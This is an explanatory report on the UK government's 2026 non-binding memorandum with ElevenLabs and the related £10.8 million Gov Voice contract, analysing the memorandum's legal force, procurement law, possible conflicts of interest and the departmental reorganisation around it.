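# The UK government's memorandum with ElevenLabs on voice AI

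## The agreement, the parties and the events around it

On Monday 8 June 2026 the UK government published a memorandum of understanding with ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices and AI systems that talk with people on the phone. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, signed for the government, and Mateusz Staniszewski, the chief executive, signed for the company. The two sides agreed to look at how AI could make public services easier to use, to continue joint research on how people react to AI voices, and to develop British skills in voice technology. The agreement is voluntary and does not oblige the government to buy anything. Later in 2026 ElevenLabs won a £10.8 million government contract, Gov Voice, for an AI phone-answering platform that many public bodies can share.

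### What a memorandum of understanding is

A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. It can look like a contract, with numbered sections and signatures at the bottom, but whether a court would enforce it depends more on its wording than its title. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) ends by stating that it is "voluntary, not legally binding". Neither party could therefore sue the other if the company lost interest or the government never ran a single trial.

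Governments sign memorandums partly because they are quick. A department that wants to make a large purchase normally has to run a competition under the Procurement Act 2023, the law on public purchasing, and competitions are slow. The one for Gov Voice took almost seven months from the first notice to suppliers to the award notice. A memorandum involves no purchase, so a minister can sign one without a tender or a budget. It also gives officials and a company's engineers a recognised reason to meet and exchange information before anyone has decided what to buy, or whether to buy at all.

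Both sides also want the publicity. The minister can point to a fast-growing company that is investing in Britain, and ElevenLabs can tell other governments that the UK has signed with it. The company announced the memorandum in the same post as its new London headquarters and a plan to double its UK staff. But neither side gets any assurance that the other will deliver. The Next Web's *The UK just signed an AI deal with ElevenLabs* counted the memorandum as the UK's fifth such deal with a leading AI company and described these agreements as signals of "intent rather than obligation".

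Press accounts of the memorandum contain two small errors. The Next Web said it was published on a Sunday, but the date on GOV.UK, the government's website, is Monday 8 June. Horton (2026), in *UK Government signs AI partnership with ElevenLabs to improve accessibility of public services*, described a collaboration running "through to 2030", but the memorandum contains no end date.

### ElevenLabs and what it sells

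Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski, both Polish, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. The company has offices in London, New York, Warsaw and San Francisco, according to Dina (2026), in *ElevenLabs lists five services on the UK government's GBP 14B cloud framework*. The memorandum describes it as a company founded in the UK with its European headquarters in London, but Dina found that the supplier on most of its entries in the government's online catalogue is Eleven Labs Inc., an American corporation.

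ElevenLabs' original business is speech synthesis, or text-to-speech, which turns written text into spoken audio. Speech recognition, or transcription, turns speech into text. Generation Digital's *ElevenLabs*, a reseller's entry in the same government catalogue, lists synthesis in more than 70 languages and transcription in 99.

Voice cloning is a special case of synthesis in which software uses recordings of a particular person to make a synthetic voice that sounds like them and can say sentences they never spoke. ElevenLabs gives the technology free to people losing their speech to motor neurone disease or head and neck cancer, so that they can keep talking in something close to their own voice. It also licenses the voices of celebrities, including Michael Caine. Fraudsters can also use cloned voices, which is one reason a security institute is interested in the company.

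A voice agent is an AI system that uses these parts to hold a conversation, unlike older phone menus, where the caller presses 1 for billing. It listens to the caller, works out a reply and speaks it, and it can often carry out a task too, such as issuing a refund. ElevenLabs says its agents talk to 4 million British and other European customers of Revolut, a financial app, in 30 languages. Trainline, which sells rail tickets, uses them to handle refunds, and the delivery company Deliveroo uses them to ring people who have applied to be riders.

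ElevenLabs had become a large business by the time of the signing. The Next Web reported that it finished 2025 with more than $330 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions and other continuing contracts. In February 2026 it raised $500 million from investors at a valuation of $11 billion. Its UK workforce was still modest, at about 100 employees, judging by the company's plan to double it to 200 during the year.

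Governments were a newer market for ElevenLabs. In February 2026 it launched ElevenLabs for Government, a programme for public bodies, and by June it was working with Ukraine, the Czech Republic and Greece. ElevenLabs said its work with the UK would draw on this programme. By the time of the memorandum, then, the company already had a product on sale to governments, and it hoped to be paid to solve the public-service problems it had agreed to explore.

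### The government's side

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed for the government. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created it in 2023 to give science and technology their own department. After Labour won the 2024 election, ministers moved two teams into DSIT, according to Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*: the Government Digital Service, which works to modernise public services online, and the government's in-house AI incubator. By June 2026, DSIT housed AI policy, the security researchers and the digital service, which made it a natural partner for an agreement that touched on all three.

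The security researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It tests leading models, many of them before release, and advises ministers on what it finds. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Its research areas include how AI could influence people's views.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had been working with ElevenLabs since February, under an earlier memorandum that runs for three years. Under that agreement, ElevenLabs gave the government access to its most advanced voice models for controlled experiments. AISI's *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs* sets out two questions for the work: how well people can tell an AI from a human in a live spoken conversation, and how their trust and behaviour change depending on which they believe they are talking to. The June memorandum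 extends this research, which was the part of the agreed work already under way.

The policy behind the memorandum is the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a 50-point programme that Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched in January 2025. According to City AM's *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026), Starmer had help from the technology investor Matt Clifford and promised to "mainline AI into the veins" of the economy. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* recorded 38 of the 50 commitments as met. The memorandum cites the plan four times and takes the aim of its passage on attracting skilled people directly from it.

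### What happened to DSIT

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT in his first week, about six weeks after the signing. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Government Digital Service went to the culture department, and AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of Whitehall. The UK government's press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*, published two days later, placed AISI more specifically in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office.

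Narayan has been promoted since the signing, when he was a parliamentary under-secretary, the lowest rank of minister. According to his official biography, the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, he became Minister of State for AI on 20 July, a post split between the Cabinet Office and the business department. He now attends Cabinet, and his brief includes AISI and the use of AI in the public sector, so he is still responsible for most of what he agreed to in June.

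The exception is the digital service. The memorandum's section on public services covers how people reach government information and services online, and the team with the most experience of that now answers to a minister in a different department. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop gives this separation as a prime example of what is wrong with the break-up. She argues that DSIT was able to consider AI alongside the government's wider digital strategy, and that three departments with broader briefs will find that harder.

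Ministers argued instead that technology is not a separate sector and belongs inside the departments where it can have the most direct effect. They may prove right over several years, but any reorganisation delays work in the short run. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, quotes a consultant who had given up on getting any work done with the government before September or October.

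The memorandum survived DSIT's end, in the sense that it contained little for the change to disrupt. Its opening lines name the UK government, not only DSIT, as the company's partner. But the sections on public services and skills name DSIT as the partner, and the text has no procedure for transferring those tasks. The official procurement record, DSIT's *GOV Voice* (2026), also still lists the department as the buyer, although the award notice came out more than six weeks after the Cabinet Office announced the department's end.

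### Timeline, February to December 2026

- February: ElevenLabs raises $500 million at a valuation of $11 billion.
- Week of 9 February: the company launches ElevenLabs for Government.
- 16 February: DSIT asks suppliers of AI voice technology what they could offer government call centres, the first public step towards Gov Voice.
- 18 February: ElevenLabs announces its three-year research partnership with AISI.
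- 2 March: suppliers' answers to DSIT fall due.
- 29 May: DSIT opens the competition for the Gov Voice contract.
- 8 June: the government publishes the memorandum.
- 20 July: Narayan becomes Minister of State for AI.
- 22 July: the Cabinet Office publishes details of DSIT's break-up.
- 24 July: the government announces an AI Taskforce, which Narayan is to lead, with the former science minister Lord Vallance as its chair.
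- 27 August: the Indian state of Karnataka is exploring pilot projects with the company, according to Rediff's *Karnataka Government Partners With ElevenLabs For AI-Powered Citizen Services* (2026).
- 7 September: the award notice for Gov Voice appears.
- 11 September: Dina reports that five ElevenLabs services are on G-Cloud 15, a catalogue from which public bodies can buy without running their own tender.
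- 1 October: the company's valuation has doubled to $22 billion, reports Ingham (2026), in *ElevenLabs doubles valuation to $22bn after $300m employee share sale*.
- 24 October: the new government sets out its own AI package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).
- 2 December: Narayan, still in post, names the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies, in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

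DSIT was already looking for a voice supplier in February, before the memorandum. In its first notice, it asked companies what they had already deployed, how well it scaled and how they charged for it. The competition opened ten days before the memorandum came out. When Narayan and Staniszewski signed, the minister's department was still choosing a supplier for the contract, which ElevenLabs later won.

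That overlap is awkward, but the dates alone are not evidence that the memorandum helped the company's bid. The memorandum addresses this concern: "It does not prejudice future procurement decisions." The two projects also differ in subject. Gov Voice is for people who telephone a public body, while the memorandum's section on public services covers what people can find and do online and does not mention phone calls.

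## What the memorandum says and what force it has

The memorandum is about 600 words long, and more than half of it is introduction. Three numbered sections, on public services, AI security and skills, contain a total of six undertakings. Two sentences at the end make clear that neither side has to carry any of them out.

Much of the wording comes from earlier agreements. The opening line about AI as potentially "the most transformative technology of our time" also appears in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025). The aim of improving how citizens "access government information and services online" comes from the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). That aim suited Anthropic, whose main product is a chatbot. DSIT kept the phrase for ElevenLabs, which may be why the memorandum's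 section on public services never mentions voices.

### The six undertakings

Under Section 1 of the published memorandum, DSIT and ElevenLabs "will partner to explore" how AI can improve access to government information and services online. The section also covers sharing expertise on Service Standard point 5, the government's rule that everyone must be able to use its services. It lists the intended beneficiaries: people with visual impairments, users of assistive technologies, people with low literacy or little confidence online, and speakers of Welsh and the UK's many other languages. It does not make clear who would share expertise with whom. Either side could advise the other, since ElevenLabs knows about synthetic voices and the Government Digital Service, then part of DSIT, looks after the standard.

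"Explore" is the weakest verb in the document. The parties could satisfy it with a few meetings, without running a trial or providing a working service. The Next Web rightly called the accessibility applications "concrete and testable", but neither party undertook to test them.

Section 2 is firmer because the work already existed. ElevenLabs and AISI "will continue and deepen" their research partnership, including controlled studies of whether people can detect AI-generated voices and how a voice agent's characteristics affect users' perceptions. It is much harder to judge whether research has deepened than whether it has continued. The section does not specify whether AISI will publish the results, and it does not mention access to the company's models, which the February memorandum covers.

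Section 3 contains three undertakings. DSIT and ElevenLabs will "collaborate" to develop British AI talent and attract specialists from abroad, particularly in voice and audio AI. They will also "explore" how AI can help people retrain as jobs change. ElevenLabs "will continue to invest" in Britain, in both its technical and its business teams, but the text specifies neither a sum nor a number of jobs. The first two undertakings are joint, and the government makes none on its own.

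An outsider could tell fairly clearly whether the parties had kept to two of the agreement's six points.

| Undertaking | Who | Can an outsider check it? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore AI for online government services | DSIT and ElevenLabs | Partly | A published trial, or records of meetings |
| Share expertise on Service Standard point 5 | Not stated | Partly | New guidance, or correspondence |
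| Continue and deepen security research | ElevenLabs and AISI | Yes, for "continue" | Published studies |
| Develop and attract AI talent | DSIT and ElevenLabs | Barely | A joint scheme with places or funding |
| Explore AI for retraining workers | DSIT and ElevenLabs | Barely | A pilot course, or records of meetings |
| Continue to invest in the UK | ElevenLabs | Yes | Staff numbers, offices and company accounts |

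The two points that are easiest to check both begin with "continue". The research was already under way, and ElevenLabs had its own commercial reasons to hire in London, so success on either point would be weak evidence that the memorandum had changed anything. Its effect would have to appear in the new work on public services and skills, where the wording is loosest.

### What "not legally binding" means

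The memorandum's closing clause describes it as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". In English law, an agreement is a contract only if the parties intended to create legal relations, which roughly means that they intended a court to be able to hold them to it. A leading modern statement of the test is in the UK Supreme Court's *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller Gmbh & Company KG* (2010). In the passage that UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* quotes, Lord Clarke explained that a court looks at what the parties communicated to each other "by words or conduct", rather than at their private state of mind, and asks whether this shows, judged objectively, that they intended to be bound and had agreed on all the essential terms.

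A Lexis+ UK note on the 2024 High Court case Sundorne v Geminor advises that the heading "memorandum of understanding" may influence a judge but is not conclusive. Foot Anstey's *Memorandums of Understanding*, discussing the same case, points out that some businesses do expect to be bound by their memorandums. A party that denies it intended to be bound may have to prove that it had no such intention, which Chambers' *The dangers of informality in contractual dealings* describes as "a potentially heavy burden".

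An express clause avoids most of that argument. It is particularly useful here because all six undertakings use "will", which on its own sounds like a promise. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Synthesia on AI opportunities* (2026), published the same day, Synthesia, an AI video company, more cautiously "intends" to support several of the government's aims.

The clause also covers the whole document, although companies often make a few terms of a memorandum binding, such as confidentiality or the choice of governing law, according to Bird & Bird's *Memorandums of Understanding*. Even without the clause, a claim for breach would probably fail because the terms are too vague. For example, a judge could not order ElevenLabs to deepen a partnership without a way to tell whether it had done so.

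The memorandum is "without prejudice to any binding agreements", which means it does not affect contracts. If a department signs one with ElevenLabs, as happened with Gov Voice, either side can enforce that contract on its own terms. The final sentence, on procurement, leaves the government free to buy from ElevenLabs, a competitor or nobody.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which DSIT agreed in December 2025, has fuller wording on procurement. Under it, taking part would "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any current or future competition. The parties also stated that they did not intend to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in a later purchase. With ElevenLabs, DSIT went back to the short sentence from the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements, although it had a tender for voice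 technology open at the time. The longer wording would not have been binding either, but it would have dealt more directly with the worry that the agreement could favour ElevenLabs in that tender.

### The laws that still apply

The closing clause governs only what the two parties owe each other, so it cannot release the government from its duties to everyone else. Courts can review whether a public body has acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, with or without a contract. They sometimes hold a public body to a clear promise, but a promise to explore something is hardly clear enough. Purchases must still follow procurement law, under which a losing bidder who believed the memorandum had made a competition unfair could challenge the award. In a letter to the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, Narayan (2026) wrote that procurement decisions depend on value for money, security and the effective delivery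 of public services.

Anyone can also use freedom of information law to ask a public body for records it holds, such as minutes of meetings with ElevenLabs. Officials can withhold some material, including commercially sensitive information, and the company itself does not have to answer such requests. Since the break-up of DSIT, applicants also have to work out which body to ask. Requests about AISI go to the Cabinet Office, for example, but requests about the Government Digital Service's own work go to that service. Its web page still lists DSIT's press office as the contact for journalists.

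Data protection law also applies, even though the memorandum does not mention personal data. When an MP asked about safeguards under the OpenAI agreement, Narayan (2025), in *OpenAI*, replied that it did not grant access to public data or commit the government to any spending. He added that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, kept its powers to investigate. The same is true of the ElevenLabs memorandum, which grants no data or money. In a live trial, however, the department would need a legal basis for using recordings of identifiable callers, because these are personal data. If the recordings went abroad, the department would also have to ensure that they kept an equivalent level of protection, a duty Narayan set out in his letter to Onwurah. This duty could matter because ElevenLabs sells to the government largely through an American corporation.

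### What the text leaves out

The memorandum has no budget, named services, milestones, end date, data terms or duty to report. Some of these omissions are harmless, such as the lack of a budget, since the government buys nothing under the memorandum. But without a named service or a deadline, nobody can say that the work is late, and without an end date, work under the agreement can stop without the agreement formally ending.

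The DeepMind agreement is also non-binding, but it fills several of these gaps. It lasts 36 months, rules out any financial commitment and bars the parties from processing personal data between them without a data-sharing agreement. It also names the parties as the secretary of state and Google LLC, with an address for each. The ElevenLabs memorandum gives only the company's trading name, so a reader cannot tell which of its legal entities is the partner.

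The ElevenLabs memorandum contains no metrics or any other way to judge success. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* had noted the same omission in the agreement DSIT signed with OpenAI almost a year earlier, in July 2025. Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called that agreement "very thin on detail".

Because there is no reporting duty, Parliament has to ask for information. In February 2026 a peer asked about the DeepMind agreement, and Lloyd (2026), in *DeepMind*, answered for the government that many of the commitments were still in their early phases. The next month an MP asked whether DSIT had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave examples of work in progress, such as an assistant Anthropic was developing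 for GOV.UK, but identified no agreed deliverables. Members of either House could ask the same question about ElevenLabs.

The memorandum's introduction lists "the creative economy" among the areas of cooperation, alongside public services and skills. An almost identical sentence a few paragraphs later leaves it out, and none of the three sections covers it. The drafters most likely dropped the subject and forgot to delete the first mention. It would have been difficult to cover in a few lines, since ElevenLabs' software can imitate the voices of actors and singers.

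The 2030 date in Horton's report probably has a similarly ordinary explanation. She gave no source for it, and it does not fit the three-year research partnership with AISI, which ends in early 2029. The date may come from a national target to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. That target appears in the UK government's memorandum with Synthesia and in its press release announcing both agreements, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. Another possible source is ElevenLabs' *Building the first agentic government with Ukraine*, which links the company's memorandum with Ukraine to that country's own plan for 2030. The skills target is the better guess, because a journalist covering the UK announcement would have had the press release.

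### How ElevenLabs described the agreement

The company's announcement covers the same three areas but is more definite about what will happen. The memorandum describes DSIT and ElevenLabs exploring "AI" for services "online", while the announcement says they would explore "voice AI" and does not limit this to online services. The announcement also adds elderly people and people with learning differences to the groups who should benefit. It mentions ElevenLabs' own government programme, whereas the memorandum does not mention any product.

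ElevenLabs also described the security research more broadly than the June text, which mentions only detection and perceptions. The company included the February partnership's question about changes in people's behaviour. It also gave investment figures that the memorandum lacks, for its UK staff and for a London office three times the size of the old one. These are the company's own plans, and the agreement does not oblige it to carry them out.

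ElevenLabs called the memorandum "high-level" but did not mention that it was voluntary and not legally binding. The government also left this out of its press release, where it described the company as "committing to cooperate".

The biggest difference is in the company's announcement, which quotes the minister, Narayan, as saying "we'll test how these tools work in practice". That goes well beyond exploring. A test needs a service, users and a result, and the memorandum he signed provides for none of them.

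## The Gov Voice contract

Unlike the memorandum, the Gov Voice contract has a budget and a fixed term, and the government can take the supplier to court. ElevenLabs won the contract in September 2026, three months after signing the memorandum. Reports in mid-November put the contract's value at £10.8 million.

### What the government is buying

People phone public bodies with a lot of simple questions, such as when an office opens or whether a form has arrived, and other callers wait while staff answer them. The government wants an AI voice agent to take the simple calls. DSIT describes the programme's aim as "automated handling of routine enquiries", which it expects to shorten waits and make phone services more accessible.

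Gov Voice is unusual because many organisations can share one platform. Several companies could supply a voice agent to a single call centre, but a public body that buys one on its own has to check that the system is secure, that it handles personal data lawfully and that disabled callers can use it. Under Gov Voice, a central team would do much of this work once and other bodies could rely on the result, which is roughly what DSIT means by a "centrally assured solution".

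Each organisation would still have to connect its own phone lines, decide which calls should go straight to staff and supply correct information, since one council's answers about parking permits are no use to a neighbouring council with different rules.

DSIT wants the platform to be available to central departments, councils and arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations with some independence from ministers. Its first notice in February mentioned only "government call centres". Organisations "can" adopt Gov Voice, but the description doesn't require them to, so the programme will avoid duplicated effort only if enough of them choose to.

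The contract is worth £9 million before tax over three years. If 20 organisations shared that, each would have an average of £150,000 a year. The money might pay for building the platform and showing that it works with a few early users, but it would not pay for answering the public sector's phones.

### From the first notice to the contract

DSIT began on 16 February with a market engagement notice, which a buyer uses to find out what companies can offer before it writes a tender. Suppliers had to email the department for a questionnaire and return it by noon on 2 March. DSIT asked about existing systems and prices, how suppliers evaluated their AI, and how well it worked with other software. The notice listed the contract's value as £1 and its length as four days, which were obviously placeholders for a form that requires an entry.

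DSIT also marked the work as particularly suitable for small and medium-sized companies, charities and social enterprises. It had some reason to want smaller firms, having set a 40% target for them across the department and its arm's-length bodies. ElevenLabs is too large to count as a small or medium-sized company.

The competition opened on 29 May with a tender notice, in which DSIT estimated the contract's value at £9 million. Suppliers could ask questions until 16 June, and bids were due on 23 June. That gave companies 25 days, the shortest period the Procurement Act normally allows when they can bid electronically and have all the documents from the start. A tight deadline favours suppliers with a finished product over small companies that have to find partners first, although anyone who had answered the February questionnaire would have expected the tender.

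Performance reportedly counted for 60% of a bid's score and capability for 30%. The other 10%, the usual minimum in central government contracts, was for social value, which means wider benefits such as jobs and training. Price therefore had no separate share. DSIT may have fixed its budget in advance and compared what each company could do with it, or price may have been scored under one of the other headings.

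Assessing the bids took up to eleven weeks, during which DSIT was broken up. The award notice appeared on 7 September. The Act then requires a standstill period of at least eight working days so that losing bidders can challenge the decision before the buyer signs. For Gov Voice, this ran to the end of 16 September. The contract reportedly lasts 12 months, and the government can extend it by up to two years.

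The value in the November reports matches the estimate in the tender notice, since £9 million plus 20% value added tax is £10.8 million. The larger figure therefore does not mean that the cost rose between May and November. The match also supports the idea of a fixed budget or a ceiling, because competitive bidding would be unlikely to produce exactly the buyer's original estimate.

ElevenLabs may not receive the full £10.8 million in its first year, or ever. The Act tells buyers to estimate the most they could expect to pay, including under any extension. If DSIT followed that rule, the sum covers up to three years, and the government could stop after one and spend much less.

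It is less clear who now manages the contract. When a department closes, its contracts normally pass to whichever department takes over the work, and Gov Voice could plausibly belong with either the Cabinet Office or the culture department. This matters because a shared platform needs an owner who can persuade other organisations to join.

### The Department for Work and Pensions bought its own

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most benefits, was already buying a similar system when DSIT started work on Gov Voice. DWP serves about 20 million people. Its contact centres handle millions of calls a year across around 200 sites, according to Think Digital Partners' *DWP goes shopping for AI to handle benefit calls* (2026).

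DWP's tender notice, *Conversational AI Platform* (2026), describes software for "natural language call steering". Callers explain in their own words why they are ringing, instead of choosing from a menu, and the software sends them to the right adviser or to a self-service option. The platform is mainly meant to route calls, while Gov Voice is supposed to answer them. The two overlap in self-service, where a caller may get what they need without speaking to a person. Both tenders also carry the official product code for interactive voice response software.

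| | Gov Voice | DWP's platform |
|---|---|---|
| First public notice | 16 February 2026 | 12 June 2025 |
| Tender notice | 29 May 2026 | 2 January 2026 |
| Estimated value before VAT | £9 million | £19.5 million |
| Longest possible term | 3 years (reported) | 6 years |
| Main job | Answer routine enquiries | Find out why people are calling and route them |
| Intended users | The whole public sector | DWP |
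| Scoring | 60% performance, 30% capability, 10% social value (reported) | Lowest cost per quality point |

Over their longest terms, the two contracts come to about the same amount per year. DSIT had £3 million a year for Gov Voice, a platform meant for everyone, and DWP planned to spend £3.25 million a year on steering its own callers.

DWP also chose a winner differently. It planned to shortlist up to five suppliers based on three comparable projects they had carried out, then divide the whole-life cost of each bid by its quality score. The bid with the lowest cost per point would win, so a more expensive bid could win only if its quality score was high enough to make up for the price. For example, an £18 million bid with 90 points would cost £200,000 per point and beat a £15 million bid with 70 points, which would cost about £214,000 per point.

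The simplest explanation for the two separate purchases is timing. DWP's *Conversational AI Platform* (2025), the official record of the purchase, begins with a notice from June 2025, eight months before DSIT approached the market. By November DWP had talked to suppliers and revised its cost estimate, using new usage forecasts. Applications closed on 2 February 2026, two weeks before DSIT's first notice. To use DSIT's platform instead, DWP would have had to stop a well-advanced purchase and wait for a platform that did not exist.

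DWP's needs are also unusual. The software has to work with a contact centre that serves 27 business groups, including specialist services for debt recovery and for people with complex needs. DWP wanted it to run in the UK, in a cloud environment of its own. The department considered splitting the contract between suppliers but decided this could cost too much to manage and add technical risk.

These are decent reasons, but they leave Gov Voice without an obvious first customer. DWP runs the largest contact centre platform in government, and its contract could last until July 2032, well after Gov Voice's longest reported term. It planned to choose a supplier by 1 June 2026. Stotles, a website that tracks public tenders, lists the contract as awarded but does not name the winner. DWP could still use Gov Voice for particular phone lines, and the two systems could work together if their suppliers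 made them compatible. Otherwise the government will pay for two systems that are both meant to identify why somebody has called.

### Whether the memorandum helped ElevenLabs win

The memorandum came out on 8 June, 15 days before Gov Voice bids were due. A rival would have seen the minister whose department was running the competition sign an agreement with one of the likely bidders. ElevenLabs announced that the agreement's purpose was "to find new ways to use voice AI to improve public services", which could also describe the purpose of Gov Voice.

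A rival might reasonably have worried that ElevenLabs could have picked up useful information while negotiating the memorandum, such as which services DSIT most wanted to automate. It might also have worried that the officials scoring the bids would find it awkward to reject a company their minister had just presented as a partner. HTN's *DWP posts £19.5 million tender for conversational AI* (2026) noted that DSIT was by then partnering with Anthropic, an earlier signatory, so companies could also see that a memorandum sometimes led to further work.

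ElevenLabs had also announced its research partnership with AISI two days after the first Gov Voice notice. So for almost the entire procurement, one part of DSIT was studying the company's voice models while another was deciding whether to buy from it. This did not necessarily help the company, because researchers who test a product closely also learn its weaknesses.

Section 12 of the Procurement Act requires a buyer to treat suppliers the same unless a difference between them justifies different treatment. The buyer must also have regard to the importance of acting with integrity and being seen to do so.

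Section 16, on market engagement, lets a buyer ask companies for advice before it writes a tender, but the buyer must take steps to prevent those that take part from gaining an unfair advantage. It must exclude any company whose unfair advantage it cannot remove. Section 16 would apply to the February questionnaire and possibly to any earlier talks about the memorandum in which Gov Voice came up. After the tender came out on 29 May, the general duty in section 12 was more relevant.

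Under the conflict-of-interest rules in sections 81 to 83 of the Act, a buyer must look for personal, professional or financial interests among the people involved in a purchase, including ministers, and stop them from giving any supplier an unfair advantage. It must write a conflicts assessment before it publishes the tender notice and keep it up to date. Signing a memorandum does not obviously give a minister an interest of this kind, but signing one with a likely bidder during a tender seems a good example of circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to believe, wrongly, that there is a conflict. If a buyer knows of such circumstances, its assessment must record what it has done to show that there is no conflict.

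DWP's tender notice confirms that the department had prepared a conflicts assessment. Bidders with a possible conflict might have to sign an "ethical wall agreement", which typically keeps people with inside information away from the team writing the bid. They would also have to send a letter explaining the risks and what they had done about them.

The government would first point to the memorandum's sentence on procurement. Its reference to "future" decisions is slightly awkward because the Gov Voice competition was already under way, but the decision was still three months off, so the sentence covers it on any natural reading. A bigger weakness is that the sentence states a principle but provides no way to put it into effect. For instance, it does not keep the officials who worked on the memorandum away from the bids.

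The competition is a better answer. Other companies could bid, and for eight days after the memorandum appeared they could still ask DSIT questions about it. The Act entitled losing bidders to a summary of how DSIT had assessed their tenders, and they could have stopped the government from signing by going to court during the standstill period. The contract went ahead, so no such challenge blocked it. This is only mildly reassuring, because suppliers rarely sue a customer they hope to sell to later.

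ElevenLabs was also a strong candidate on its merits and could easily have won without any help. It already had voice agents handling calls for large companies, and performance and capability reportedly made up 90% of the score. The memorandum overlaps most clearly with the remaining 10%, which was for social value, since ElevenLabs had just made public promises about British jobs and skills. But assessors are supposed to score the social value a bidder will deliver through the contract, so general plans to hire people in London should not have counted.

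There is no public evidence that ElevenLabs gained an advantage, but internal documents could settle the matter. The most useful would be the conflicts assessment, because comparing the version from before 29 May with any later one would show whether officials had considered the memorandum. A list of the people who drafted the tender and scored the bids would show whether any of them had also worked on the memorandum. Minutes of DSIT's meetings with ElevenLabs between February and September would show whether they discussed Gov Voice.

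The scores also matter. A clear win on performance, judged by assessors who had no part in the memorandum, would largely remove the concern, but a narrow win on a subjective question would not. The number of bids, which buyers normally enter in the award notice, gives some idea of how competitive the process was. Freedom of information requests could obtain some of this material, though probably not the details of losing bids.

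### The redacted exit schedule

Buyers have to publish a copy of any contract worth more than £5 million within 90 days of signing it. The government redacted the exit schedule in the Gov Voice contract. The critics who pointed this out do not allege wrongdoing.

An exit schedule normally sets out what the supplier must hand over when a contract ends, how long it must help the buyer move to a new system and who pays for that help. These terms matter more for Gov Voice than for most software because many organisations could depend on it. If 30 councils had connected their phone lines to the platform, replacing ElevenLabs would mean changing 30 services at once.

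Call records and written answers to common questions are ordinary data, so the government could easily move them to another supplier, provided that the contract gives it the right to export them. The instructions that control how the agent behaves are harder to move, because engineers will have adjusted them to suit one company's models. A competitor might not offer the synthetic voice that callers have come to recognise. Without the exit schedule, outsiders cannot tell which of these the government would keep, so it is difficult to judge how dependent it could become on a foreign supplier.

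The redaction may have an ordinary explanation, since the Act lets buyers withhold sensitive commercial information when the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in publishing it. The schedule could reveal what ElevenLabs charges for help with a transfer, or technical details useful to an attacker. It is less clear why the whole schedule would be sensitive. DWP based its contract on the government's Mid-Tier Contract, a template published on GOV.UK that includes standard exit terms. If DSIT used the same template, it could have published those terms and redacted only the prices and technical details.

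The contract's first term is 12 months, so the government will have to decide by about autumn 2027 whether to extend it. The government's bargaining position will depend partly on how easily it could leave.

### Buying from the G-Cloud catalogue

Public bodies can also buy from ElevenLabs without using Gov Voice, through the G-Cloud 15 catalogue. The company's five services there cover voice agents, transcription, dubbing and speech synthesis. DSIT had already published the Gov Voice award on 7 September, four days before Dina presented the catalogue as a new route from the June memorandum to a sale.

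G-Cloud is a framework agreement, so the government settles the main terms with suppliers in advance. A hospital trust that wants to turn its leaflets into audio can search the catalogue, compare the entries and order from the supplier that best fits its needs. G-Cloud 15 is worth about £14 billion over four years, compared with £4.8 billion for the agreement it replaces.

A catalogue listing is weak evidence of demand, because it doesn't guarantee a supplier any business and ElevenLabs shares the framework with many other companies, about 90% of them small or medium-sized. One of the five entries, from the reseller, Generation Digital, includes voice cloning and voice agents as well as the simpler tools.

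For an organisation that only needs narration or transcripts, G-Cloud is the sensible choice, because Gov Voice is for answering phones. Both offer voice agents, so Gov Voice will have to compete with G-Cloud listings, including its own supplier's. A council could order a voice agent through G-Cloud from ElevenLabs or a competitor and have more control over how it works. It would then have to do its own checks on security, data protection and accessibility, which Gov Voice is supposed to save organisations from repeating.

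### Progress by December 2026

No public body had announced a phone line running on Gov Voice by early December 2026. The government could not have signed the contract before 17 September, so the lack of an announcement is not a sign of trouble. The platform must pass security and data protection checks before it takes real calls, and the first organisation to use it must connect its phone system and test the answers.

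The first official sign of a working service may be an entry in the government's register of algorithmic tools, where central departments have to describe AI systems that deal directly with the public. Evidence of whether it works will take longer. For a contract of this size, the Act normally requires the buyer to publish at least three performance indicators. The resolution rate, the share of calls that a voice agent settles without passing them to staff, is an obvious candidate. The buyer normally has to report on the indicators at least once a year, so the first report could come as late as autumn 2027, when the government may already have decided whether to keep ElevenLabs for another two years.

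## How a voice agent answers a call to a public service

Suppose a tenant rings the council because a Housing Benefit payment hasn't arrived. Councils pay that benefit, so Gov Voice could one day take the call. ElevenLabs lists simple status checks among the first jobs that governments give its agents, and this looks like one. Even a simple check requires the agent to understand the question, identify the caller, find the right payment record and explain it correctly.

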